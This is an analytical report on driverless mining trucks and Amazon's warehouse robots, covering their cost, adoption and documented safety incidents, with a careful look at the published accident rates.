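Driverless trucks are still a small minority of haul trucks. When there were just over 2,000 of them, they made up about 3.5% of the world's active haul trucks, according to *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, a presentation by Michael McNinch from the US government's mining research division. In China the share is now about 10%, according to a Reuters figure cited in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026).

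The trucks are also concentrated in a few big operations. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April 2026, and its customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with its driverless system since 2008. *Full Self Hauling* (Borrás, 2026) reports that Volvo's driverless fleet had moved 3 million tonnes by September 2026.

Rio Tinto's purchases may be better evidence of profit than any of these totals. According to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*, the company expected about 130 trucks, or 30% of its fleet, to be autonomous by the end of the year its driverless railway came into service. The share had reached about 84% by the time of the BBC's visit and is now about 90%, according to Rio Tinto's operations page, which Nordqvist cites. The company doesn't publish its costs, but it knows them and has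 kept buying. This may be partly because it had already paid for the network and the control room, which makes each further truck cheaper to add.

### Where the money comes from

Driverless trucks gain mainly by running more hours, because they do not stop for lunch or a change of shift. In a press release in Mining Magazine's *Rio Tinto hits autonomous milestone*, Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours more than a conventional truck in 2017, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. If a conventional truck runs for 5,500 hours a year, 700 more is an increase of about 13%.

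A mine with driverless trucks also needs fewer people. Chimbwanda and colleagues put staffing at 4.5 people per truck with drivers and fewer than 0.8 without, so a fleet of 100 trucks would need about 370 fewer people. Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation, since drivers had become controllers, learned to operate other machines or moved to sites with manual trucks. Shane Roulstone, who coordinates an alliance representing mine workers in the Pilbara, expects these openings to run out eventually.

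Steadier driving reduces wear and saves fuel, about 13% in the studies that Chimbwanda and colleagues cite. The effect on tyres depends on the road. Suncor reported longer tyre life, but Ayres warns that driverless trucks usually travel faster than manned ones and hit every pothole, so a bad road damages them sooner.

Most of the productivity figures come from companies that own or sell the trucks:

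- Rio Tinto's head of Pilbara mines estimated a gain of about 15% when he spoke to the BBC.
- Komatsu credits its trucks with a 15% improvement in "effective utilisation" at Rio Tinto's sites, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*.
- Fortescue, another Pilbara iron ore company, had gained 30% by 2019, according to Leonida.
- A copper complex in Brazil that added 19 driverless trucks to a mixed fleet moved about 7% more material, according to company disclosures collected by the trade publication Skillings.

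Academic work does little to check these numbers. Chimbwanda and colleagues repeat gains of up to 30% and Rio Tinto's 700 hours from earlier publications. They could not combine the results of the 51 sources they reviewed because the studies measure different outcomes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick write that the savings companies expected "appear to have been achieved", but one source they cite for this is the industry's own Guidelines Group. A mine that automates also rebuilds its roads and retrains its staff, and better roads alone would make manned trucks faster. A fair test would compare driverless and manned trucks on the same improved roads.

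More truck hours also add little if the excavator cannot keep up. Trucks can queue there or at the dump, and when they arrive without a break, the excavator operator loses one chance for a short rest. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard at one mine that the excavator operators' workload had increased.

### Where it doesn't pay

Observers estimate that Rio Tinto has spent several billion dollars on automation in the Pilbara, according to the BBC. A mine has to buy trucks or conversion kits, a network, a control room, detailed maps and protection against hackers. It then pays for software support, specialist technicians and better road maintenance for as long as the system runs.

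Many of these costs are much the same for five trucks as for fifty, so small mines take longer to recover them. Suppose the network and control room cost $20 million, each truck costs another $1 million to convert, and each converted truck saves $600,000 a year. A mine with 50 trucks spends $70 million and recovers it in a little over two years. A mine with five trucks spends $25 million and needs more than eight years, by which time it may have run out of ore. Ayres observed that by 2019 it had become more common for new mines, and those with enough life remaining, to consider driverless trucks.

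*Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) attributes slow uptake after 2008 to high capital costs, poor connectivity, old systems and uncertain returns at smaller mines. In 2020, less than 1% of trucks, drills and underground loaders were autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated. By November 2025 the share was 4.2%, and ten mines had 30% of that equipment.

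Route changes add to the cost, because each new road or tipping edge needs a survey before a truck can use it. Existing mines also have to run both driverless and manned trucks during the changeover. One mine with 82 trucks to convert mixed the two kinds from the start, because its road network was too complicated for separate fleets. Its control system treats the manned trucks as driverless, which depends on their drivers behaving accordingly. The coal mine with the heavy training load compromised by using driverless trucks to haul waste rock and manned trucks to haul coal. The two fleets use different excavators and dumps but share the main roads.

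Driverless trucks may be becoming more economical at small sites. Caterpillar (2025) has designed a 65-tonne truck for driverless work in quarries and small mines. The cement maker Heidelberg Materials agreed to put a system from the start-up Pronto on more than 100 trucks over three years, according to Mining Technology. Simulations cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that automation benefits small trucks more than large ones. This is plausible because a driver's wage is a larger share of the cost per tonne in a small truck.

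### More places, more machines

Suncor took about five years to bring driverless trucks to a new climate, although the trucks' job stayed the same. When it began looking at them around 2013, they had worked only in the deserts of Western Australia and northern Chile, which get 25 to 40 millimetres of rain a year. Suncor's site gets about 420 millimetres, its temperatures vary by about 78°C over the year, and the ground is soft. Two manufacturers tested their trucks through all four seasons, on ice rinks and mud puddles that Suncor made for the tests. Six trucks and one excavator then worked in a separate area for a couple of years, and full deployment began in 2017.

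Driverless trucks have since moved into other kinds of mining. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* lists iron ore, copper, gold, coal, oil sands, lithium and traprock, a stone used in construction, among the materials its trucks now haul. Komatsu's 1,000th truck went to a gold mine in Nevada. Edstrom (2026), in *The Evolution of Epiroc's Deep Automation Solution*, reports that Epiroc, a Swedish equipment maker, is bringing its automated underground trucks to the surface.

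Other machines have followed the trucks. In 2014, an Australian mine drilled the first fully automated production bench, one of the steps cut into a pit. In 2021, Rio Tinto announced three driverless water trucks that detect dry, dusty ground and spray it. According to Nordqvist, CiDi planned to add vehicles for carrying explosives in the third quarter of 2026 and drills in early 2027. Bulldozers still need more attention. In one system that Haight and Burgess-Limerick observed, a remote operator supervised up to four of them.

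Mines can also convert trucks they already own. Epiroc put 54 Caterpillar and 24 Hitachi trucks under one control system at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia (Epiroc, 2025). These 78 trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). Heidelberg has ordered the same system for an Australian quarry (Cassels, *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry*, 2026). Hitachi has partnered with Pronto to develop automation for any make of truck (Skillings).

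Very little of this makes any one machine more general, since driverless trucks still only haul and driverless drills still only drill. The machines share the map, the network and the traffic control, so a mine that has paid for these can add another single-purpose machine more cheaply. The mine also has a particular reason to automate its water carts, because they are among the manned vehicles that keep crossing the trucks' permission lines. Epiroc's system is more general in that it can drive trucks of different makes, but they all do the same job.

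Some trucks are even becoming more specialised. EACON (2026) has put its system on a 136-tonne electric truck with no cab and no fixed front or rear. The truck can drive up to an excavator in one direction and leave in the other, so it rarely needs to turn around. But without a cab, nobody can climb in and drive it when the automation fails.

The pressure to widen the domain seems to come mostly from manufacturers, who can sell the same development work again at every new mine. An owner such as Rio Tinto gains more from automating the rest of its own fleet. New sites still need new evidence, and the existing record is too short to demonstrate SIL 3. That would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, on unchanged software, and Komatsu's trucks at Rio Tinto had run for only 8.9 million hours by 2024.

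### The excavator

In 2023, Haight and Burgess-Limerick still saw no near-term prospect of automated excavators or shovels, even though an excavator works in a much smaller area than a truck and so might seem easier to automate. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 1999. But mining companies concluded that the cost and risk of driverless excavators outweighed the benefits, according to a 2011 assessment that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, and the technology has been used to assist operators instead.

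Mines seem to have more to gain from automating trucks than shovels, partly because they have more trucks. In 2019 Suncor had about 150 of the largest trucks and 25 large shovels, or six trucks to each shovel, so automating all the shovels would replace only a sixth as many operators as automating the trucks. A shovel that stops because it can't identify a rock also leaves six trucks waiting, whereas a truck that stops may delay only one load. Digging is harder to specify in advance than driving, because every bucketful changes the rock face, while a truck can follow the same lane all day. Haight and Burgess-Limerick add that there is no strong safety reason to remove the shovel operator.

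These calculations can change. Komatsu and Caterpillar are developing excavators without operators, and Rio Tinto is watching their progress closely, according to the BBC. An underground site in Rüdersdorf, Germany, so far has one battery-electric loader that works by itself for up to eight hours a shift, according to company disclosures in Skillings.

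## Accidents and near misses in automated mines

Excavator operators spend whole shifts a few metres from driverless trucks, and other people drive among the trucks to grade and water the roads and recover broken machines. Most public information about the resulting accidents comes from Western Australia, where the state regulator publishes short summaries of incidents mines report. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents involving automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs.

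In 18 of the truck incidents, a manned vehicle entered the stretch of road that the control system had reserved for a driverless truck. The truck braked, but the vehicles still collided in seven cases. Ten trucks lost traction on wet roads, and another ten incidents began with a mechanical or electrical fault. A few incidents had little to do with automation. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp, and an exploding tyre damaged the cab. The mine had to report this as a potentially serious incident, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick count it as a benefit of automation, because a driver might otherwise have been in the cab.

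The summaries can't give an accident rate, since they don't record how many hours the trucks ran, and the fleet grew a great deal over those eleven years. They also cover only a fraction of incidents. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports 432 incidents with driverless trucks in about four years at a single iron ore mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as BHP's Jimblebar. That is eight times as many as the regulator's summaries contain for the whole state. The researchers at first missed many of the driverless incidents in the mine's own database because staff had filed them under "financial" impacts instead of "safety".

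Most summaries are also too short to explain much. When a driverless drill hit a parked light vehicle in 2018, for instance, the summary didn't explain why the drill's obstacle detection had failed. However, the regulator published proper accounts of a few incidents.

### A turn that nobody had marked

On a night shift in August 2014, a control room operator at Jimblebar directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the turn on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that showed the trucks' planned paths, but was not fully aware of where this truck was going and recognised the danger too late to get out of the way.

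The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. A loaded truck takes about 36 metres to stop from that speed, given the half-second reaction and dry-road braking assumed earlier. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the water cart's driver, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

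No part of the truck had broken. It followed its assigned route and braked when it detected an obstacle. WorkSafe WA blamed the mine's process for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. The truck was inside its operational design domain (ODD) as the software described it, but the road looked ordinary to the driver of the water cart. Western Australian mines later began using software that predicts where a manned vehicle is heading, so that trucks can slow down earlier.

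Similar mismatches between the map and the actual mine recur throughout the record. In May 2018, a driverless drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because the updated boundary in the control system was wrong. Workers called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks entered closed areas after someone in a light vehicle forgot to lock the area in the software.

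Trucks there also reversed over banks of earth that were missing from the map. A truck's sensors would correctly detect the bank, and the truck would stop. A technician would then check the map, see nothing in the way and override the stop, and the truck would back over the bank to reach its dumping point.

Keeping the map accurate has become a large part of the work. For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about the work still done by people. The employees built the virtual model of the mine, cleared objects that the trucks had detected and called trucks in to be loaded. A mine with drivers can operate with an inaccurate map in its dispatch system because the drivers can see where they are going.

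### Trucks that drove off by themselves

Driverless trucks stop when they lose their connection, which is supposed to be the safe response. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at an open pit, and two driverless trucks stopped. Mine staff believed neither could restart by itself, so they sent two operators to drive the trucks away manually.

In fact both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because manned vehicles nearby had lost their connections, and the control system was holding the trucks outside the protective bubbles around those vehicles. Staff had also given instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. As the operators were about to board, somebody deactivated the last disconnected vehicle, which removed its bubble from the system. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab and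 took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) lists several problems that, if corrected, could have prevented the incident. The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary stop that the system can end, rather than "suspended" mode, in which people may approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not check the lights, perhaps because earlier communication faults had made them less wary. Staff could override functions that the designers had intended as critical safety controls. The trucks also failed to detect somebody about to climb aboard.

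Haight and Burgess-Limerick stress that every system worked as designed. The trucks might have satisfied the European rule for driverless road vehicles, which lets a vehicle set off once its own checks confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Here the cause was a bubble in the software, which had gone. But a stopped truck is safe for a person on foot only if it stays stopped, so WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, to make those states recognisable on the ground, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control.

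At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a driverless truck lost its Wi-Fi signal while reversing and stopped. When the signal returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it. The driverless truck stayed where it was at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said that this was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, because something had clearly gone wrong in the communication between the truck and the control room.

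Nobody was in the truck's way at Christmas Creek, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the outcome could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind it. The industry site Open Autonomy calls such incidents minor and reports that mines have responded by improving training and procedures for lost communications.

### Wet roads

In March 2019, during heavy rain, an empty driverless truck lost traction, slid out of its lane and collided with a loaded one. In February 2020, after rain at an open pit, another driverless truck ran into the back of the one ahead on a ramp. Nobody was aboard any of the four trucks.

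The driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not sense that a road was wet, whereas a driver can see it, slow down and warn the others. The trucks relied on traction control and on somebody entering a lower speed limit for that stretch of the map. If nobody did, they kept driving at dry-road speed.

In July 2017, according to the regulator's summary, an unloaded truck was coming down a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels slipped because there was too much water on the ramp. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 kilometres an hour, still in its lane, but then crossed the edge of its programmed path. This triggered the hardest braking available, and the truck slid left into a bank of earth nine seconds after the first slip. Engineers who checked the truck's data concluded that it had operated as designed. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* adds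 that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide.

Stopping as a fallback can itself cause an accident. When trucks at Jimblebar lost their connection, they stopped at once, which often carried them out of their lanes. In the early days, a truck that reached a 20-kilometre-an-hour zone would immediately brake from 60. Trucks also slid when they braked for an object that appeared suddenly, and they could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle. Stopping for everything may be good enough on a dry, closed road, but each unnecessary stop on a wet road risks a skid. Pascoe and colleagues traced 116 of the 432 driverless incidents to road conditions, more than to any other hazard, and a further 38 to lost communications.

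Whether driverless trucks slide more often than trucks with drivers is still uncertain. Pascoe and colleagues describe slides as more frequent without drivers, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider the question open. They do suspect that an alert, experienced driver would have noticed the conditions in many of these cases.

The trade magazine E&MJ reported that external factors, not the autonomous system, caused both the March 2019 collision and the one at Fortescue a month earlier. That depends on what counts as the system. Rain falls on open pits and wireless networks drop out, so the trucks have to handle both. If the trucks need a person to enter a speed limit whenever it rains, that person is part of the system, and forgetting to enter the limit is a system failure.

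### People who work around the machines

Drivers of manned vehicles have a screen that shows where the autonomous trucks are about to go, but it can distract them from the road. In December 2014, a driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats while approaching an intersection, and the vehicle and an autonomous truck stopped about 4 metres apart. The next month, another driver was zooming out to find a truck's path when the truck's headlights swung towards him. On a night shift in June 2019, a water cart driver dazzled by a light tower relied on the screen, misread a truck's position and stopped 3 metres from the truck.

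While a dozer is cleaning up around an excavator, the control system can move the trucks' lane from one side of the excavator to the other. A dozer operator who isn't watching the display may suddenly have a lane running through the work area. Clean-up machines were involved in 66 of the driverless incidents at Jimblebar.

Some drivers seem to rely on the trucks to stop. In January 2018, a driverless truck was starting to turn right at an intersection when a light vehicle came from the opposite direction and kept going. The truck braked and stopped, and the light vehicle passed less than 10 metres from it. The driver didn't make an emergency call or tell a supervisor, and the incident was discovered only in replays of the truck's data. Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it hard to imagine anyone overlooking a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver probably went through on purpose,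 trusting the truck to stop.

Trusting a driverless truck to stop would be justified on most days, but its wheels can lock on a slippery road. In March 2016, a water cart driver saw a driverless truck on the screen, decided there was enough room and drove on. The truck braked, but its wheels locked and it hit the cart. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think it plausible that somebody could die when a driver trusts the truck to stop and the road is slippery.

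Over-trust also undermines the calculation behind a safety function, which starts from how often a person gets in the truck's way. If drivers cut in front of the truck ten times as often because they expect it to stop, there will be ten times as many collisions, even though the stop is no less reliable.

Supervisors also miss hazards. In May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a trainee was supervising three semi-automatic dozers from a remote station. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one dozer, an excavator operator clearing loose rock from the pit wall moved past the end of an earth bank and into the strip where another dozer was working. That dozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it 1.5 metres sideways into the wall and hit it several more times, because its programmed destination was on the other side of the excavator. After about 14 seconds, the dozer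 had lost traction, and its control system shut it down. The excavator operator was unhurt.

The station showed the dozer's camera views only in a small side panel. No collision-avoidance system was running. Only a written procedure kept manned machines out of the strip, and neither the dozer nor the excavator could enforce it.

### Comparing the rates

Trucks with drivers also have accidents, so these incidents mean little without a comparison. Pascoe and colleagues provide one for Jimblebar. They classified 998 truck incidents in the mine's own safety database from the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing over to driverless trucks. Pascoe has worked on the introduction and daily running of such a system. The hours in this table were calculated from the published counts and rates.

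| Jimblebar, 2014 to 2018 | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Hours driven | about 585,000 | about 499,000 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| People injured in or around a truck | 136 | 3 |
| Failures to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Truck left its assigned lane | no such category | 190 |
| Truck detected a machine on a possible collision path | no such category | 135 |

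The incident rate is about 11% lower for driverless trucks than for trucks with drivers. If both kinds were equally prone to incidents, and the incidents were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. This is weak evidence that driverless trucks are safer, and safety is their main selling point after cost.

But the two totals count very different events. Trucks with drivers produced nearly 40 times as many injuries per hour, commonly to the back, neck and shoulders, from heavy loading, long sitting and rough roads. Removing the driver removes those injuries almost by definition. The driverless total consists mostly of lane departures and detections, which have no counterpart in the list for manned trucks. A driver who drifts out of a lane and back probably won't file a report. Without those two categories, the driverless rate would be about 214 per million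 hours. That figure is too low, because some of the lane departures were slides, which are counted for manned trucks.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a much more impressive figure from the same paper. They report that the incident rate at Jimblebar fell by more than 90%, from 590 per million hours to 51. They do not mention the comparison of 968 with 866.

The rates differ partly because 968 and 866 are each for one kind of truck over the whole period, whereas 590 and 51 are for all the site's trucks in the first year and the last. But the paper also gives an overall rate of 921, which is higher than the rate in every year (589, 858, 724, 540 and 51). This would be impossible if the annual and overall rates were calculated from the same data. The annual rates must therefore rest on more hours or fewer incidents than the overall one, and Pascoe and colleagues don't explain which.

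Nearly all of the fall also comes in the final year, when the rate drops from 540 to 51. The mine was expanding at the time, so automation was not the only change. The comparison between the two kinds of truck is probably safer to use, since its incident counts at least add up to 998.

The other favourable figures come from the companies themselves. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at sites with drivers. Most of its driverless sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that those sites may differ from the rest in ways other than automation. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar detected machines on a possible collision path about 270 times per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate, so Rio Tinto must be counting only much closer calls.

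BHP reported 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. It also claimed a 90% reduction in potentially fatal near misses between vehicles at Jimblebar and Newman, according to AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to 'eliminate' fatalities*. These percentages are hard to assess without the incident counts and hours behind them.

Still, the figures all point in the same direction, and at least one reason is clear. The control system gives each stretch of road to one truck at a time, so failures to give way between trucks fell to zero. A large reduction in collisions between trucks is quite believable, but it's harder to be confident that the people who still drive among them are safer.

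### Keeping people out altogether

Underground mines have mostly avoided this problem by closing off the area where the machines work. Since 2006, more than 50 mines have installed partly automated loaders. An operator in a control room fills the bucket with broken rock by remote control, and the loader then drives itself along a tunnel to the dump, tips its load and returns. The Finsch diamond mine in South Africa had automated vehicles by 2006, and an access control system kept unauthorised people out of their area.

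Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders, which they attribute at least partly to keeping all other vehicles and pedestrians out of the area. But even with the barrier in place, mines have started automated machines while people were still inside the closed-off area, working at another rock face.

Closing off tunnels gets in the way of other work. At Northparkes in Australia, crews could no longer reach or pass through the sections where automated loaders were running, which affected many of their tasks, and the mine needed three attempts to introduce the loaders successfully. Another mine gave up on automated loaders because they stopped whenever they came too close to the wall of its main tunnel, a spiral with tight turns. Human drivers had forced their loaders round, sometimes scraping the wall.

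Automated loaders can be about 24% more productive where the layout suits them, because they can keep working through shift changes and blasting, when people cannot. Closing zones to people helps less in an open pit, because people operate the graders, water carts and excavators that the trucks depend on.

A railway comes closer than a mine to being free of people. Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system, which cost $940 million, runs driverless ore trains from 16 mines in the Pilbara to two ports, over 1,700 kilometres of track. The trains are 2.4 kilometres long. An average round trip covers about 800 kilometres and takes 40 hours, including loading and unloading. Staff in Perth monitor both the trains and the company's trucks.

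The track confines a train much more firmly than a digital map confines a truck, because no software update can send a train where there is no track. The public meets the trains mainly at level crossings, and Rio Tinto says it has fitted all public crossings with cameras and upgraded them to the highest safety standards. The company also expected to avoid almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year by no longer driving crews to and from trains mid-journey. In the remote Pilbara, that may be a considerable part of the safety benefit.

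About a year after the trains entered service, Rio Tinto announced that they had "safely travelled" more than 4.5 million kilometres autonomously. We can't learn much about rare accidents from such a short record. Better crossings also don't prevent derailments or collisions between trains.

### Escondida and the claim that nobody is exposed

In July 2025, BHP finished introducing 33 driverless trucks and eight driverless drills in one part of Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine. In late August, a workers' union reported that a driverless truck had collided with a shovel on the 25th and that another had overturned a week earlier. It called this "a huge risk to the safety of workers". The union has often criticised BHP and gone on strike during contract negotiations, so it had a reason to publicise the accidents.

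BHP replied that one of the two incidents had happened in March and that it was still investigating the collision with the shovel, which it said had put nobody in danger. According to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, the company said it had trained more than 4,800 workers and "totally eliminated" people's exposure to danger when material is moved in the pit. The union reported no injuries, but its leader, Patricio Tapia, said workers still do other jobs near the trucks, such as maintaining the roads.

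Tapia's point is a good one, because most of the collisions with manned vehicles in Western Australia involved people doing this kind of work. Large shovels also normally have an operator, so either the shovel at Escondida had nobody in it, or BHP doesn't regard a person in the cab as exposed.

In July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one of the two workers inside and leaving the other with life-threatening injuries, according to Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026). Xinhua did not mention whether the truck had a driver. Until investigators establish this, the death is not evidence for or against driverless trucks.

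None of the incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe killed anyone, but deaths are also rare in trucks with drivers. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012. If the state had 1,000 haul trucks in those years, each running 5,500 hours a year, that would be one fatal incident in about 14 million hours. Komatsu's driverless trucks at Rio Tinto had run 8.9 million hours by 2024. At that rate, trucks with drivers would run that many hours without a death slightly more than half the time.

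The worldwide fleet of more than 5,600 trucks could now run about 31 million hours a year. At the same rate, it would have roughly two fatal incidents a year, so a few years without any would be real evidence of improvement. But about two-thirds of those trucks are in China, and when Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked worldwide for detailed incident reports, they could get them only from Australia.

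## Amazon's warehouse robots

A warehouse can keep people away from its machines much more completely than an open-pit mine can. In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry the shelves to workers who stand at the edge of the floor, so for most of the day nobody needs to walk among the machines. The start-up Kiva Systems designed this arrangement, and Amazon bought the company in 2012 for about $775 million in cash.

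### Shelves that come to the worker

In a conventional warehouse for online orders, workers walk between the shelves and collect items for several customers at once, and other workers then sort the items into separate orders. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, describe how their company, Kiva, removed the walking and the sorting. The stock sits on shelving units about three feet square. A low robot drives under a unit, lifts it, carries it to a worker's station at the perimeter and turns the correct side towards the worker. A laser pointer marks the item, the worker puts it in a box, and the robot parks the unit in any free space.

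The warehouse floor is a grid, and the robots compute short routes across it with a standard textbook method. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that they follow bar codes and routes already mapped by somebody. Wurman and colleagues write that this known environment greatly simplified the design and made the system practical. A robot that breaks down can stop where it is, because the others drive around it.

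At an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut, O'Brien watched robots that he describes as half-ton devices carry six-foot shelves behind a chain-link fence. The fence provides most of the safety, because the robots don't have to recognise people as long as nobody is inside it. Recognising people was the hardest part of making a haul truck safe.

Wurman and colleagues illustrate the savings with an imaginary bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day, each with two different products. Conventional automation needs about 75 workers on each of two eight-hour shifts. A Kiva station presents a new shelf face every six seconds, or 600 an hour. At a more cautious 500 picks an hour, the day's 200,000 picks take 400 hours, which requires 25 workers per shift. Employing 50 fewer workers per shift at $10 an hour saves $8,000 a day, or 8 cents a box, and $2 million over 250 working days. Kiva usually projected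 a payback of one to three years, which would allow this warehouse to spend $2 million to $6 million on about 200 robots and everything that goes with them.

These figures come from the seller, but an early customer's purchases support them. The office supplier Staples started with 30 robots in 2006 and more than quadrupled the system within a few months. Workers using the robots filled orders more than twice as fast as colleagues using the old conveyors.

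Kiva's owners have had little reason to make the robots more general because, as at Staples, a warehouse that needs more capacity can add more floor of the same kind. In a trial at a candy warehouse, the robots spread through doorways into three rooms, and Wurman and colleagues say that a system with 50 stations takes weeks to set up. By contrast, Suncor needed about five years to bring driverless trucks to a new climate.

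According to O'Brien, Amazon had 15,000 of these robots in 2014 and more than 200,000 in 2019. By mid-2025 it had deployed its millionth robot of any type, and its fleet was spread over more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,300 robots per site. By comparison, there are fewer than 6,000 driverless haul trucks in the world.

### When a person has to go in

Staff sometimes have to enter the robots' gated area because toys fall off the shelves or robots get stuck. In Kiva's early systems, they could first use the software to close part of the floor to robots. When an electrician needed to drive a cherry picker onto one customer's floor to reach the rafters, staff closed a large area, and the robots went around it and kept the stations supplied.

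At Amazon, workers used to mark the grid cells where they were going to work, as an Amazon executive explained in an article by Tangermann. The robots avoided the marked cells, but the worker might not be in them, which is the same weakness that the maps in driverless mines have. Amazon then developed a vest that signals the wearer's position, and introduced it at more than 25 sites in about a year, according to TechCrunch. The wearer switches on an access path before stepping onto the floor. Robots slow down or change their routes to avoid the area, and Amazon says any robot that gets too close stops.

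Once a worker is inside, their safety depends on a limit by rule, which works only if they put on the vest and switch it on, and the signal gets through. A vest is harder to remove by mistake than the software bubble that was holding back two haul trucks at the Australian pit in 2019, and the robots also have their own obstacle detection. Still, Amanda Taillon, who goes in to pick up fallen items in Connecticut, told O'Brien that hearing robots she couldn't see was "a little nerve-racking at first".

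People also enter the robots' area far more often than anyone steps in front of a haul truck. At one Californian site, 25 to 30 people on a shift wear the vest. If they make a total of 100 entries per shift, over two shifts a day, that is 73,000 entries a year, and a system that failed once in 1,000 entries would fail 73 times a year. Few of those failures would hurt anybody, since a robot would also have to be heading for the worker and fail to detect them with its own sensors. But a failure rate that might be acceptable for a rarely used safety function is much too high here.

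More automation may increase the number of people who have to go in. Amazon says its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Many of them work on the machines.

### Hazards that a fence cannot contain

On 5 December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, releasing the ingredient that makes pepper spray burn. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and medics treated 30 more at the scene, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). A fence around the machine would not have contained the gas. Official investigators did not say what kind of machine it was, so it may not have been a shelf-carrying robot.

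A haul truck carries only rock, whereas a large warehouse may stock hundreds of thousands of products, and the selection changes all the time. Engineers therefore have to consider what is on the shelves, even if the floor never changes, because a robot that follows its route perfectly can still drop a battery or crush an aerosol.

The British online grocer Ocado went further than Amazon in keeping people out. Its robots run along rails on top of a large grid, lifting crates of groceries from the stacks below, and nobody works among them. In February 2019, a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Ocado traced it to an electrical fault in a charging unit, which ignited a robot's plastic lid. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at its warehouse in Erith and started another fire, which damaged only a small part of the grid.

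No robot left its domain in either case. Ocado's grid protects people from collisions very well, but it also packs fuel, batteries and machinery closely together where firefighters have trouble reaching them. Wurman and colleagues advertise that a Kiva system has no single point of failure, because the rest of the warehouse keeps running when one robot breaks down. That is true when a motor fails, but a burning robot can stop the whole warehouse, and stopping the robots does not put out the fire.

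### Robots outside the fence

Proteus, which Amazon introduced in 2022, moves carts full of customer orders through parts of the warehouse where people work. Its task is hardly broader than that of the Kiva robots, which also carry things from one point to another, but it works in more places and has more contact with people. Amazon says Proteus can navigate safely around employees in "open and unrestricted areas". Without a fence to keep people away, the robot has to detect them itself and relies on its sensors and brakes to prevent collisions.

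This is much easier for a cart than for a truck. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, with the half-second reaction and the braking assumed earlier for the haul truck, a robot stops within about 1.3 metres, compared with 30 for the loaded truck. A cart can therefore stop for anything in its way without first identifying it. There is also no rain indoors, and an unnecessary stop mainly delays the cart.

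Competitors had sold robots of this kind for years. Melonee Wise, who ran one of these companies, told O'Brien that Amazon's machines were "robots that live in cages". Amazon has kept the cages and added Proteus to work outside them, so the older robots have not had to become more capable.

Amazon's robot arms stay in one spot, but their task is widening. The Robin arm sorts sealed packages, and by 2023 Amazon had more than 1,000 of them, which had helped sort over 2 billion packages. Sparrow, which Amazon unveiled in 2022, picks up individual products, so it must handle many more shapes and materials. Vulcan, which followed in 2025, has force sensors and works in the same crowded shelving units as the human pickers.

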